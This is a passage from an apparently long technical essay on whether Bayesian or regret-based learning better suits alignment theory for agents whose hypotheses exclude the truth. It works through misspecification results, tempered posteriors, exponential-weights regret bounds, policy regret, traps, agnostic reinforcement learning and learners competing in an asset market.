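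They repair this by putting the reward into the update. After each toss, the learner multiplies a hypothesis's weight by e raised to the reward that acting on it would have earned. Seven heads and three tails then multiply the odds of the 0.9 hypothesis against the 0.45 hypothesis by e⁴, or about 55, and the learner soon calls heads. Massari and Newton prove that the rule ends up with the hypotheses in the class that lead to the highest-reward actions. They add that if reward determines reproduction, learners who use such a rule can invade a population of ordinary Bayesians. The repair is easy to apply to the coin because the toss doesn't depend on the call, so the learner can always work out what the other call would have earned.

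### Benign cases, ties and endless swings

Misspecification is often harmless, as it was with the alternating flips. Linear regression is a more practical example. It models a number as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise, and the standard version assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of the same width everywhere. Even when that assumption is false, the hypothesis with the least KL divergence also has the smallest average squared error. A statistician who wants accurate predictions can therefore accept a false model of the noise, provided that the posterior converges to this hypothesis.

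If two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior may never settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and a learner who thinks that the chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. 400 flips of a fair coin typically give something like 210 heads and 190 tails, which puts the odds at 4²⁰, about a trillion to one, in favor of 0.8. The surplus of heads over tails keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

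If the learner only predicts tosses, this does no harm, because either prediction is right half the time. It can do harm in other decisions, such as whether to take the earlier bet that pays 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails. A learner who is sure the chance of heads is 0.8 expects to gain 0.4 on average and accepts, but on a fair coin the bet loses 0.5 on average.

A smaller version of the problem remains when one hypothesis is nearer the truth. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the learner will eventually settle on 0.8, but after 50 flips there is still about a one in ten chance that the posterior does not favor 0.8. If the true chance were 0.8, the probability of this would be less than one in ten thousand. So even when a misspecified learner eventually settles on the nearer hypothesis, it may need far more data than the theory of well-specified learners suggests.

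Berk's theorem does not apply to the doubling blocks in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, because no fixed distribution generates the flips. When a new block begins, the forecast from Laplace's rule favors the wrong outcome by about two to one. The forecast returns to one half only after a third of the block, and until then a learner that predicts the outcome it rates likelier is wrong every time.

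The Bayesian learner makes about 340 wrong calls in the first 1,023 flips, and calling heads every time or tails every time would do no better. It does about as well as any hypothesis in its class, or better, and is clearly beaten only by rules outside the class, such as "call whatever came up last", which is wrong about once per block. An agent with low regret against the two constant calls would look no better than this learner. Both would need a richer class to do well, so the doubling blocks support the claim that forecasts can fail to settle, but they are weak evidence for preferring regret-based models.

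### Worse than a hypothesis in its own class

Two results by the statistician Peter Grünwald and his coauthors are harder for a Bayesian to dismiss, because the learner does worse than a hypothesis it started with, judged by a standard that makes the KL-nearest hypothesis the right one. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that the learner can keep doing worse forever.

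The learner has to guess a yes-or-no label from a list of features. It has infinitely many classifiers, each of which reads off one feature. One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. All the others are worse. They are always right on easy examples and guess at random on hard ones, so if 70% of examples are hard, each is wrong 35% of the time. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner turns each classifier into a probability distribution in a standard way, by assuming that its errors are equally likely on every example. This assumption is false, which makes the prior misspecified.

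After 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard, any given bad classifier has a 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ chance of being right on every one, but the list is infinite, so one of the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ or so will have a perfect record by luck. If the prior falls off slowly along the list, that classifier has a prior probability of roughly 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, and it fits the data perfectly. The good classifier may have a large prior probability, but it has made about 2,000 mistakes, and the labels have a probability of only about 2⁻⁷²¹⁹ under it. The lucky classifier therefore has a much higher posterior probability. It will make mistakes on later examples, but by then another classifier further down the list will have a perfect record, so the learner's error rate stays near 35%. The construction works for any error rate up to about 36%.

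Grünwald and Langford also give a method that uses the same classifiers and the same prior and does reach the best error rate. It picks the classifier with the lowest sum of observed error rate and a penalty, where the penalty depends on the prior P(c) and the number of examples m:

√[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m]

Another learning method provably works for every distribution that might generate the examples. The argument for regret needs this contrast between an agnostic guarantee and the failure of Bayes' rule in the same setting. The failure depends on a class of unlimited complexity, because with finitely many classifiers the Bayesian learner would eventually run out of ones that fit the examples by luck.

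The same thing happens in a more ordinary problem. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), the published version of their 2014 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen ran linear regressions with 50 possible inputs, only four of which affected the output. The learner had to work out how many inputs to include and what weights to give them. In one experiment, the data fitted the model's assumptions. In the other, they replaced about half the data points, chosen by coin toss, with points whose inputs and output were all exactly zero.

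These extra points lie exactly on the line that the learner should find, and they break only the assumption that the noise is equally large everywhere. Yet standard Bayesian averaging did very well in the first experiment and badly in the second, where its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until there were about 100 data points. It included too many inputs and overestimated its own accuracy. It recovered with enough data, but this took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. In the first experiment, the extra inputs had made almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many inputs it would never recover, though they did not prove this.

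Demski and Garrabrant's guarantee for Bayesian prediction still holds here, but it covers only the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) of the posterior-weighted average of all the hypotheses, which can behave unlike any of them. Hypotheses with too many inputs have very low noise levels. Their predictions match where the inputs are zero and differ elsewhere, so their average is narrow at the zero points and spread out everywhere else. This happens to match the true noise pattern, which no single hypothesis can represent. The average therefore beat the best hypothesis on log loss for the first 100 data points or so, even though its actual predictions were poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

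Hypercompression can occur only when some mixture of the hypotheses in a class is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. Misspecification is called "bad" when such a mixture exists and "benign" when it doesn't. If a class contains all mixtures of its hypotheses, misspecification is always benign in this sense. However, the usual regression models don't contain all their mixtures, and adding them would mean allowing combinations of arbitrarily many bell curves. A learner can at least notice the problem. At about 90 data points, the learner's averaged predictions had beaten those of the best hypothesis by a margin that had a probability of less than e⁻³⁰ under its own model and prior.

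### Learning more slowly

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to weaken the evidence. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

P_η(h | D) ∝ P(h) · P(D | h)^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner never learns. At η = 0.4, ten observations shift the posterior about as far as four normally would, so hypotheses that fit well by luck gain less from it. In this regression problem, if η is below some critical value, tempered updating is also equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating with a different model that does contain the truth. The usual convergence theorems then apply, although learning is slower by a constant factor.

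The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate η from the data. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a series of values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the expected log loss on the next point for a single hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior, and adds up these losses. It then uses the η with the smallest total. Scoring single hypotheses is essential because scoring their average would reward hypercompression. For the same reason, choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods gives values near 1, which doesn't fix the problem.

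In a variant of the experiment with polynomial curves, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment with the extra points, it needed about twice as much data as in the correctly specified one to reach the same accuracy, which is as good as one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was right, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

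Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their setup "evilly", and the effects were smaller when they added a little noise to the easy points. But they cite other work in which SafeBayes clearly beat standard Bayes on several real data sets, so the problem isn't purely artificial. In the 2014 version, they report that several standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing the inputs, including forms of cross-validation, also had severe trouble with these data. A method needs an agnostic guarantee for the right kind of loss, and a non-Bayesian method doesn't automatically have one.

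Grünwald and van Ommen also acknowledge in their *Supplementary material* that tempering can't fix every problem of misspecification. The 0.7 coin is a simple example. Tempering multiplies both rates at which evidence accumulates by η, so 0.45 is still the nearer hypothesis and the learner still ends up calling tails, but later. The coin learner needs to score its hypotheses by reward, unlike the regression learner, which needs to avoid giving lucky fits too much weight.

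### When actions decide what the learner sees

In all these examples the data arrive whatever the learner does. An agent that acts in the world partly chooses its own evidence, and then "the nearest hypothesis" may depend on its behavior. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed an equilibrium concept for this situation. A Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of a strategy and a belief that satisfy two conditions:

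1. The strategy is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief puts weight only on hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the truth, where each action counts in proportion to how often the strategy takes it.

If the learner's class contains the truth and its observations are rich enough to reveal it, this reduces to an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Massari and Newton work through one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so its revenue is 68 or 20. It believes that average demand is a − b · price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, lie outside this range.

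Suppose the monopolist always charges 2. The only hypothesis that predicts sales of 34 is a = 40 and b = 3, which also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100. So the monopolist raises its price. If it then always charges 10, it sells only 2 units, and every hypothesis that fits this predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price. So it cuts its price again. Neither price is stable. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. It believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, which makes the two prices look equally good. Its average revenue is about 66.7, which is 2% less than it could earn. An agent can therefore be permanently wrong about its environment and still do fairly well.

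A small change to the example makes the error larger and prevents the monopolist from detecting it. Suppose it would sell 9 units at the high price, for revenue of 90, but all its hypotheses put sales at that price at 5 or fewer. It charges 2, sells 34 units as expected, and never tries the price that would earn it 22 more. Its predictions are exactly right about everything it observes and wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

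*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that uses one model at a time and switches to a rival when the rival fits the data better by a set factor. Ba proves that even this agent can keep a wrong model forever, whatever the rival, including when the rival is correct and the data are unlimited. Roughly, the wrong model must have a self-confirming equilibrium that is stable enough for the agent to stay in it, and the agent's prior within the model must be concentrated on the beliefs that support that equilibrium. If the agent switches when a rival fits 20 times better, those beliefs need a prior probability above 1/20. A simple wrong model can be harder to dislodge than the true one because its prior is spread over fewer possibilities. In one application, overconfidence about one's own ability persists under a wide range of conditions, while underconfidence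 tends to correct itself.

Self-confirming errors don't require a misspecified prior, as the matching-pennies players who were afraid to leave their routines showed. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter had described such priors in 2015 and called them dogmatic. Suppose an agent has a routine that earns 0.5 per round. It gives probability 0.6 to a hypothesis on which any departure from the routine means zero reward forever, and 0.4 to the true environment, where departing would earn 1 per round. Departing has an expected value of 0.4 per round, so the agent keeps to the routine. As long as it does, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the probabilities never change. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, there is a version of the universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. Kosoy calls the problem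 "Bayesian paranoia" and gives the example of an agent that never lifts its left arm because it thinks that doing so might send it to hell.

Dogmatic priors show that the Bayesian guarantees are weaker than premise 2 of the argument from misspecification says, but also that fixing misspecification would not be enough. The agent's caution is still reasonable given its prior. If the hypothesis it fears were true, a single experiment would ruin the agent, and a learner that experiments freely would do much worse.

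### Priors that are slightly wrong

The main result that offsets these failures is a bound on how much reward an agent can lose because of a small error in its prior. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, by Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Those averages are drawn from a true prior, but the agent uses Thompson sampling with a different one. The paper's example is a news site that has only a few chances to recommend articles before a new visitor leaves, too few to recover from bad initial assumptions.

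They measure the distance between the two priors by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. If this distance is ε, the agent acts for H rounds, and the average rewards of any two options differ by at most B, then using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

2 · H² · ε · B

With 10 rounds, rewards between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With 1,000 rounds the bound is 2,000, which is uninformative because it exceeds the most the agent could earn. The bound grows with the square of the number of rounds, H. One factor of H appears because early differences in behavior produce different data, which lead to further differences, and the other because each divergence can affect the reward in every round. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss can grow quadratically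 in the worst case, using examples with many more options than rounds. When there are few options and many rounds, ordinary regret bounds for Thompson sampling are tighter, growing only with the square root of H.

The bound holds for any pair of priors and extends to problems in which actions change the agent's situation. It covers Thompson sampling and other methods whose choices shift only gradually as the posterior shifts, but not every Bayesian method. More importantly for premise 2, it assumes that the agent is right about how each possible environment generates data and wrong only about how likely the environments are. The bound is useful when the agent's prior is slightly off. But in the case premise 1 describes, there is one true environment and the agent's prior gives it no weight. The "true prior" then puts all its weight on an environment that the agent's prior excludes, so the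 distance between the two priors is 1, the largest possible, and the bound is vacuous.

Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, reach a much bleaker conclusion about small errors. For any parametric Bayesian model, any amount of data and any distance above zero, they find another Bayesian model within that distance that leads to the opposite conclusion. Both this result and the bound can hold, as a simple case shows. Suppose one learner is certain that a coin is fair and sees 20 flips. Whatever the sequence, we can write down a second prior that differs from the first by only 0.001, the probability it places on the hypothesis that exactly this sequence will occur, followed by heads forever. A fair coin had about a one in a million chance of producing the sequence, so a learner with the second prior is now 99.9% sure that the next flip will be heads, while the first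 learner still gives heads a probability of one half.

Simchowitz and colleagues average over the data that the true prior would produce, and any particular sequence chosen in advance would almost never occur. Owhadi and Scovel let the second model depend on the data. Averaging is the fairer test if the environment is drawn from something close to the agent's prior. It is much less reassuring for an agent whose prior excludes the truth, because that agent may routinely see data to which its prior and all the nearby ones give almost no probability.

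## What regret guarantees promise, and where they stop

Premise 3 is that regret guarantees don't require the true environment to be in the hypothesis class. For a learner that chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options, and whose choices don't affect later rounds, this has a short proof. The statistician James Hannan proved the first version in 1957, for a learner that adds random noise to each option's record and then picks the option with the best total. The result also follows from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about games with several payoffs at once. Most researchers now use the exponential weights algorithm, which computer scientists developed around 1990.

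### A bound for every sequence

Suppose there are N options, each with a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. After choosing, the learner sees what every option lost, including the ones it passed over. If Lᵢ is option i's total loss so far, the learner picks option i in the next round with probability

pᵢ = exp(−η · Lᵢ) / Σ exp(−η · Lⱼ)

The learning rate η controls how quickly options with poor records lose probability. The formula looks a lot like Bayes' rule with losses in place of log-likelihoods. Massari and Newton used the same rule, apart from the learning rate and the random choice, to repair their coin learner.

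The proof follows a single quantity W, the sum of exp(−η · Lᵢ) over all the options.

1. W starts at N, because no option has lost anything yet. After T rounds it is at least exp(−η · L*), where L* is the total loss of the best option, since that option alone contributes this much.
2. Each round multiplies W by the average of exp(−η · loss) under the learner's probabilities. If the learner's expected loss in that round is ℓ, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that this average is at most exp(−η · ℓ + η²/8).
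3. After T rounds, W is therefore at most N · exp(−η · L + η² · T/8), where L is the learner's total expected loss.

Putting the two limits on W together and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + η · T/8

The left side is the learner's expected regret. A larger η shrinks one term on the right and increases the other, and the best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T · ln N / 2)

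The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from. The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows the algorithm sets them after seeing the learner's probabilities, as long as the adversary doesn't see the actual pick first.

On each toss of the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the learner calls heads or tails and loses 1 if the call is wrong. Over 10,000 tosses, the exponential-weights learner's regret is at most about 59, while the misspecified Bayesian who settled on a 0.45 chance of heads would have a regret of about 4,000. The exponential-weights learner starts by guessing at random. If the first 100 tosses include 70 heads, it calls heads with probability 0.72, which rises to 0.98 after 400 tosses in the same proportion. Its expected regret on this coin is about 30, lower than the bound because the bound also covers the worst possible sequence.

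The guarantee requires the learner to randomize. Against Nachbar's contrary opponent, a learner that never randomizes could be wrong in all 10,000 rounds. One of the two constant calls would have been right at least half the time, so the learner's regret would be at least 5,000. A learner using exponential weights is still right at most half the time in expectation against an opponent who always shows the outcome it rates less likely. But the bound implies that neither constant call would have been right more than about 5,059 times. The guarantee is compatible with the impossibility of forecasting because it ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as its comparators, which may do badly.

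No algorithm can guarantee much less regret than this. On 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, any way of calling them is right 5,000 times on average. The better of the two constant calls, picked in hindsight, is right about 5,040 times on average, by luck, so with two options no algorithm can guarantee regret below about 40. With more options, the luckiest one does better still. When N and T are both large, its expected advantage approaches √(T · ln N / 2), so no algorithm can improve the bound even by a constant factor. If a Bayesian has finitely many hypotheses and one of them is true, its regret can stay below a constant, so a guarantee that doesn't assume this must allow more regret.

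Adding options raises the regret bound slowly. With a million options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 263. An option can also be a rule for choosing. On the doubling blocks of heads and tails, we could add the rule "call whatever came up last" to the two constant calls. The rule makes at most ten mistakes in the first 1,023 flips, and regret with three options is at most 24, so the learner makes at most 34 wrong calls in expectation. The Bayesian who assumed a fixed bias made about 340, though a Bayesian who added the hypothesis that flips tend to repeat would also do well. Computation limits the number of options more than the bound does, because the algorithm keeps a separate weight for each one.

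Often the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose, as a diner learns nothing about the dishes left on the menu. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. The standard algorithm, EXP3, runs exponential weights on estimated losses. It divides the loss it sees by the probability with which it made that choice, and records zero for everything else. If it chooses an option one time in ten and loses 0.5, it records a loss of 5, which is right on average. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a regret bound for EXP3 of

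√(7 · T · N · ln N)

For two options and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 312. For a million options, it is far more than 10,000, the most the learner could lose, so it gives no useful guarantee. The bound also applies to regret averaged over the learner's random choices. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* points out that EXP3's regret can still be linear in the number of rounds, with a probability that does not shrink over time.

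### Opponents who react

In all these bounds, the regret formula holds the environment's moves fixed, which makes little sense when an opponent reacts to what the learner does. Arora and colleagues say the formula then measures a "peculiar situation" in which the opponent responds to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly plays different ones.

A learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

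A learner who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Against the moves tit-for-tat actually made, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the learner's regret is zero. But if the learner had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have too, and the learner would have earned 300. Its regret would then have been 200, since always defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500.

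Policy regret corrects the comparison by asking what each comparator would have earned if the learner had used it from the start. The reward in round t can now depend on every action so far:

policy regret = [max over c in C of Σ rₜ(c₁, …, cₜ)] − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

With "always cooperate" and "always defect" as the comparators, the two measures rank the learners in opposite orders.

| Behavior against tit-for-tat | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
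|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Keeping ordinary regret low leads the learner to a worse outcome here. Whatever the opponent does in a given round, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so each time the learner cooperates, its regret against "always defect" rises by at least 1. A no-regret learner must therefore cooperate in a vanishing fraction of rounds, and its average reward against tit-for-tat falls toward 1 when it could have had 3. Arora and colleagues note more generally that an algorithm can keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into punishing every option equally, and they say that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for ordinary regret against an opponent who adapts.

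A Bayesian can represent this situation without any new definition, because each of its hypotheses can describe how the opponent reacts. If it is sure it faces tit-for-tat, it cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last one, earning 302. But its class must include a hypothesis in which the opponent reacts. A Bayesian who believes the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability will defect in every round, however much data it sees, because defecting is better whatever that probability is.

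Switching to policy regret does not rescue premise 3, because Arora and colleagues prove that learners can't guarantee low policy regret. For any learner, take an action y that it has some probability p of choosing in the first round. The opponent assigns every action a loss of 0 in that round. In each later round, it assigns every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is about p · T, while always playing some other action would have given a loss of 0. If there are two actions, the learner chooses one of them first with probability at least one half. Taking that action as y makes the policy regret about 5,000 or more over 10,000 rounds. Ordinary regret is zero, because all the actions have the same loss in any given round.

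They also describe an opponent that is less artificial, at least where agents can model each other. It copies EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 would choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing almost uniformly at random, and its losses grow linearly with time. If a player had stuck with any one option, its losses would have grown sublinearly.

A learner can achieve low policy regret if the opponent has bounded memory, meaning its behavior depends on only the last m actions. To do so, the learner plays the same action for a batch of rounds, then passes the average payoff to an ordinary no-regret algorithm as if the batch were one round. Against tit-for-tat with batches of ten, a batch of cooperation averages 3 if the previous batch was also cooperative, and 2.7 if it was not. A batch of defection averages 1.4 after cooperation and 1 after defection. Cooperation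 now has the higher average in both cases, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

Long batches work because only the first m rounds of each batch reflect the previous one, but they also leave fewer batches to learn from. Using EXP3 within this scheme, Arora and colleagues get policy regret that grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for regret that grows like √T. The method doesn't require knowing m in advance, though the bound gets worse as m increases. The result also covers some ordinary situations, such as a penalty for switching actions. It does not cover an opponent who cooperates until the learner defects, then defects forever.

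### Traps

Defecting once against that unforgiving opponent is a trap, an action whose bad consequences the agent can never undo. Traps rule out low regret even for an agent whose hypothesis class is tiny and contains the true hypothesis.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors and must stay behind the one it picks. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every round and the right door leads to nothing, forever. In the other environment, the doors are swapped. The agent knows that it is in one of these two environments. If it goes left with probability q, its expected regret over T rounds, compared with the best policy for the true environment, is

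(1 − q) · T if the left door is the good one

q · T if the right door is the good one

These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. No policy therefore has low regret in both environments. Learning can't help, because the agent gets no evidence until the choice is already irreversible.

A Bayesian agent does have an answer. If it assigns probability 0.9 to the environment in which the left door is good, it goes left and expects a total reward of 0.9 · T, the most possible under those beliefs. A second Bayesian agent with the opposite probabilities goes right for equally good reasons. The choice depends entirely on the prior, because there is no data to correct it. This is a considerable advantage over having no answer if the prior reflects real experience with similar doors, but if the prior is arbitrary, so is the choice. A prior can also make an agent avoid traps that don't exist,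 as with the agent that never left its routine because its prior implied that leaving risked zero reward forever.

Learning theorists usually deal with traps by assuming there are none. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) is a good example because its other assumptions are weak. It shows that an agent using Thompson sampling has regret that grows more slowly than time in every environment in the class, provided that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that the way it discounts the future meets some minor conditions.

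Without that last condition, the agent is still asymptotically optimal, but this means only that it eventually does nearly as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent behind the wrong door meets this standard, since nothing it could do there would earn more reward. Richens and colleagues likewise assumed that no mistake is permanent, but in the real world a mistake can bankrupt a company, send a robot off a cliff or kill an animal.

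The guarantee for Thompson sampling also requires the truth to be in the hypothesis class, so it is not the agnostic regret bound that premise 3 needs. Low regret in every environment in a class implies nothing about regret outside it. For example, suppose a learner earns 1 in each round if it presses a good button and 0 if it presses a bad one, while it watches a coin that has no effect on the reward. Its hypothesis class contains every fixed bias of the coin. It presses the bad button for as long as the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, and the good button forever after. Whatever the bias, it presses the bad button at most three times in expectation, so its regret is small throughout the class. But if the flips always alternate, it never earns anything. This learner is contrived, but a regret bound over the class does not rule it out.

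### Reinforcement learning without a realizable class

An agnostic guarantee for an agent whose actions change its situation would have to compare it with a class of policies, in any environment at all. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study how much experience this takes. The environment is a Markov decision process, which means that its current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The agent acts for H steps, starts again, and repeats this for as many episodes as it needs. A policy assigns an action to each state, and V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in an episode. For a policy class Π, the goal is to find a policy π′ with

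V(π′) ≥ [max over π in Π of V(π)] − ε

A regret guarantee does not require the optimal policy to be in the policy class Π, or the agent to have a model of the environment. But an agent that takes a billion episodes to reach low regret may have high regret for most of that time.

The difficulty is easiest to see with a combination lock. The agent makes 30 binary choices in a row, each sequence of choices leads through different states, and one sequence out of 2³⁰, or about a billion, ends in a reward. If the policy class contains every sequence, the agent can do little except try them one at a time. A theorem that Jia and colleagues take from earlier work by Krishnamurthy and others makes this general. With A actions and S states, there are policy classes for which the number of samples must be at least of the order of

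min{A^H, |Π|, S · A} / ε²

Each of the three quantities corresponds to a brute-force method: acting at random until every sequence has come up, testing the policies one by one, or exploring every action in every state. For a long task with many states and many policies, all three methods take too long to be practical.

Agnostic learning is much easier when the learner only has to label examples, as in classifying pictures. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers, and the natural logarithm of 2³⁰ is only about 21. The learner can test every classifier on the same labeled picture, whereas an attempt at the lock tests only the policies that would have made the same 30 choices.

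The lock is just as hard for a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the combinations, even though the truth is in its class, so misspecification alone can't be the cause. A Bayesian does better only if its prior favors the right combination or if each observation lets it rule out many hypotheses. Most positive theorems in reinforcement learning rely on assumptions of the second kind, such as realizability, which means that the learner's model class includes the true dynamics. Jia and colleagues call realizability fragile, say that it rarely holds in practice, and cite results in which even mild misspecification destroys the guarantees. They therefore study the agnostic problem for a reason very close to premises 1 and 2, although the worst case turns out to be intractable.

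Some policy classes avoid the worst case. In one example from Jia and colleagues, each policy takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. There can be any number of states, and therefore of policies, but in a 30-step episode the policies can produce only 31 different action sequences. The number of samples needed grows only with the cube of the horizon. To generalize this, they define the spanning capacity of a policy class as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step in any deterministic environment. They prove that spanning capacity determines whether agnostic learning is feasible for an agent with a simulator that can try any action in any state.

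An agent in the real world can't put itself in any state it likes, so a small spanning capacity isn't enough for it to learn efficiently. Some policy classes have a small capacity but still take more than polynomially many episodes to learn. A class with small capacity can be learned efficiently if it also has the sunflower property, which means roughly that each policy behaves like one of a few core policies except in a few states of its own. Many useful classes have this structure. But the property restricts which policies the agent competes with, so the guarantee no longer covers every strategy we might want a capable agent to match.

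Expert advice doesn't solve the problem either. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can ask an optimal expert what it would do in a given state. If the expert's policy is in the class, each answer rules out the policies that disagree. Otherwise, the learner may need about as many queries as the spanning capacity, which can be exponentially large. This holds even when some policy in the class earns as much as the expert, because the expert's actions may reveal nothing about which of the learner's policies would succeed.

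These results all assume that the environment's rules stay the same from one episode to the next, but the rules may change each episode if the environment contains other learners. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* explains why such changes are harmless in simple bandit problems but very harmful in reinforcement learning. If someone secretly switches at random between two slot machines with different odds, the player in effect faces a third machine with intermediate odds, which is no harder to learn about. Switching at random between two Markov decision processes instead adds a hidden state that lasts the whole episode, and the mixture may no longer be a simple process. The paper's measure of difficulty can be exponentially larger for such mixtures than for the original processes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) cites a related family of problems in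 which regret against the best action in hindsight is exponential in the horizon, and adopts a weaker benchmark to avoid this.

Kosoy and Pathak conclude that agnostic reinforcement learning is "usually statistically intractable", with good bounds known only for very simple problems. They add that even in supervised learning, where the statistics are favorable, some natural problems are computationally easy with a realizable class and intractable without one. These are mostly worst-case results, and environments built like combination locks may be rare. A real agent might do well because its environment has a helpful structure. But a guarantee that depends on this structure makes an assumption about the environment, and premise 3 favors regret because it avoids such assumptions.

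### Plans that take years

Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, raised a further objection, which applies even without traps or combination locks. Agnostic methods evaluate a strategy by its results, and a long-term plan produces very few of them. If a plan takes ten years to pay off, an agent that acts for fifty years has five rounds. With a thousand candidate plans, the exponential-weights bound on its regret is about 4.2 out of a possible loss of 5. Even that bound assumes the agent learns how every plan would have turned out, including the 995 or more it never tried. Lowering the bound on average regret to 0.1 would take about 345 rounds, or 3,450 years.

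People do make such plans successfully. Engineers can send a probe on a ten-year flight to an outer planet without first launching thousands of probes at random, because they have a model of how bodies move under gravity. They can test the model every night against the positions of planets and moons, then use it to calculate where the probe will be in ten years. A Bayesian learns the same way. If its prior has a grain of truth, its predictions improve with each observation at a rate that doesn't depend on its goals, so it can have a reliable model long before a ten-year plan is complete.

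An agnostic learner could also use exponential weights to choose among predictive models, and its forecasts would then be nearly as good as those of the best model in its class. But this guarantee covers one prediction at a time, and small errors accumulate over a long plan. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 37% chance of being right at all 100 steps, if its errors are independent. The agent would need to know that its best model stays accurate over the whole plan, and low regret on short-term predictions doesn't establish that.

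Kosoy has accepted Taylor's point, with two qualifications. First, the convergence theorem does not cover untried plans, so a Bayesian agent also has to explore them, and fully exploring a ten-year plan takes ten years. Second, the Bayesian's advantage in long-term planning depends on a prior with a grain of truth, which, according to premise 1, a capable agent in the real world can't have.

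## Bayesian and no-regret learners in the same market

Most theorems about Bayesian and no-regret learners concern one learner in an environment without rivals. Easley and colleagues had the two compete for the same money in an asset market. They proved that either can ruin the other, depending on whether the Bayesian's prior has a grain of truth.

### Wealth as a measure of regret

In each round of the model, one of several states occurs, such as rain or dry weather. The draws are independent, with fixed probabilities that the investors may not know. Each state has an asset that pays 1 if the state occurs and nothing otherwise. Every investor divides all its wealth among the assets. Total wealth is 1 and there is one unit of each asset, so the price of an asset is the total amount investors put into it.

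Suppose Ann and Bob each have wealth 0.5. Ann puts 70% of hers on rain and Bob puts 50% of his, so the price of the rain asset is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. If it rains, Ann ends up with 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, and Bob with about 0.42. They both paid the same price, so it cancels when we compare their wealth, and Ann now has 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as much as Bob, the ratio of the fractions they put on rain.

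Over many rounds these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up. If aₜ is the fraction of an investor's wealth that was on the state that occurred in round t, then

log (Ann's wealth / Bob's wealth) = Σ log aₜ(Ann) − Σ log aₜ(Bob) + constant

where the constant is the log of their initial wealth ratio. An investor who wants the fastest expected growth therefore maximizes the expected value of log aₜ, and the way to do this is to divide its wealth in proportion to its probabilities for the states.

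The comparator class is the set of all fixed splits of wealth. The best fixed split in hindsight is the same for both investors, so its score cancels as well:

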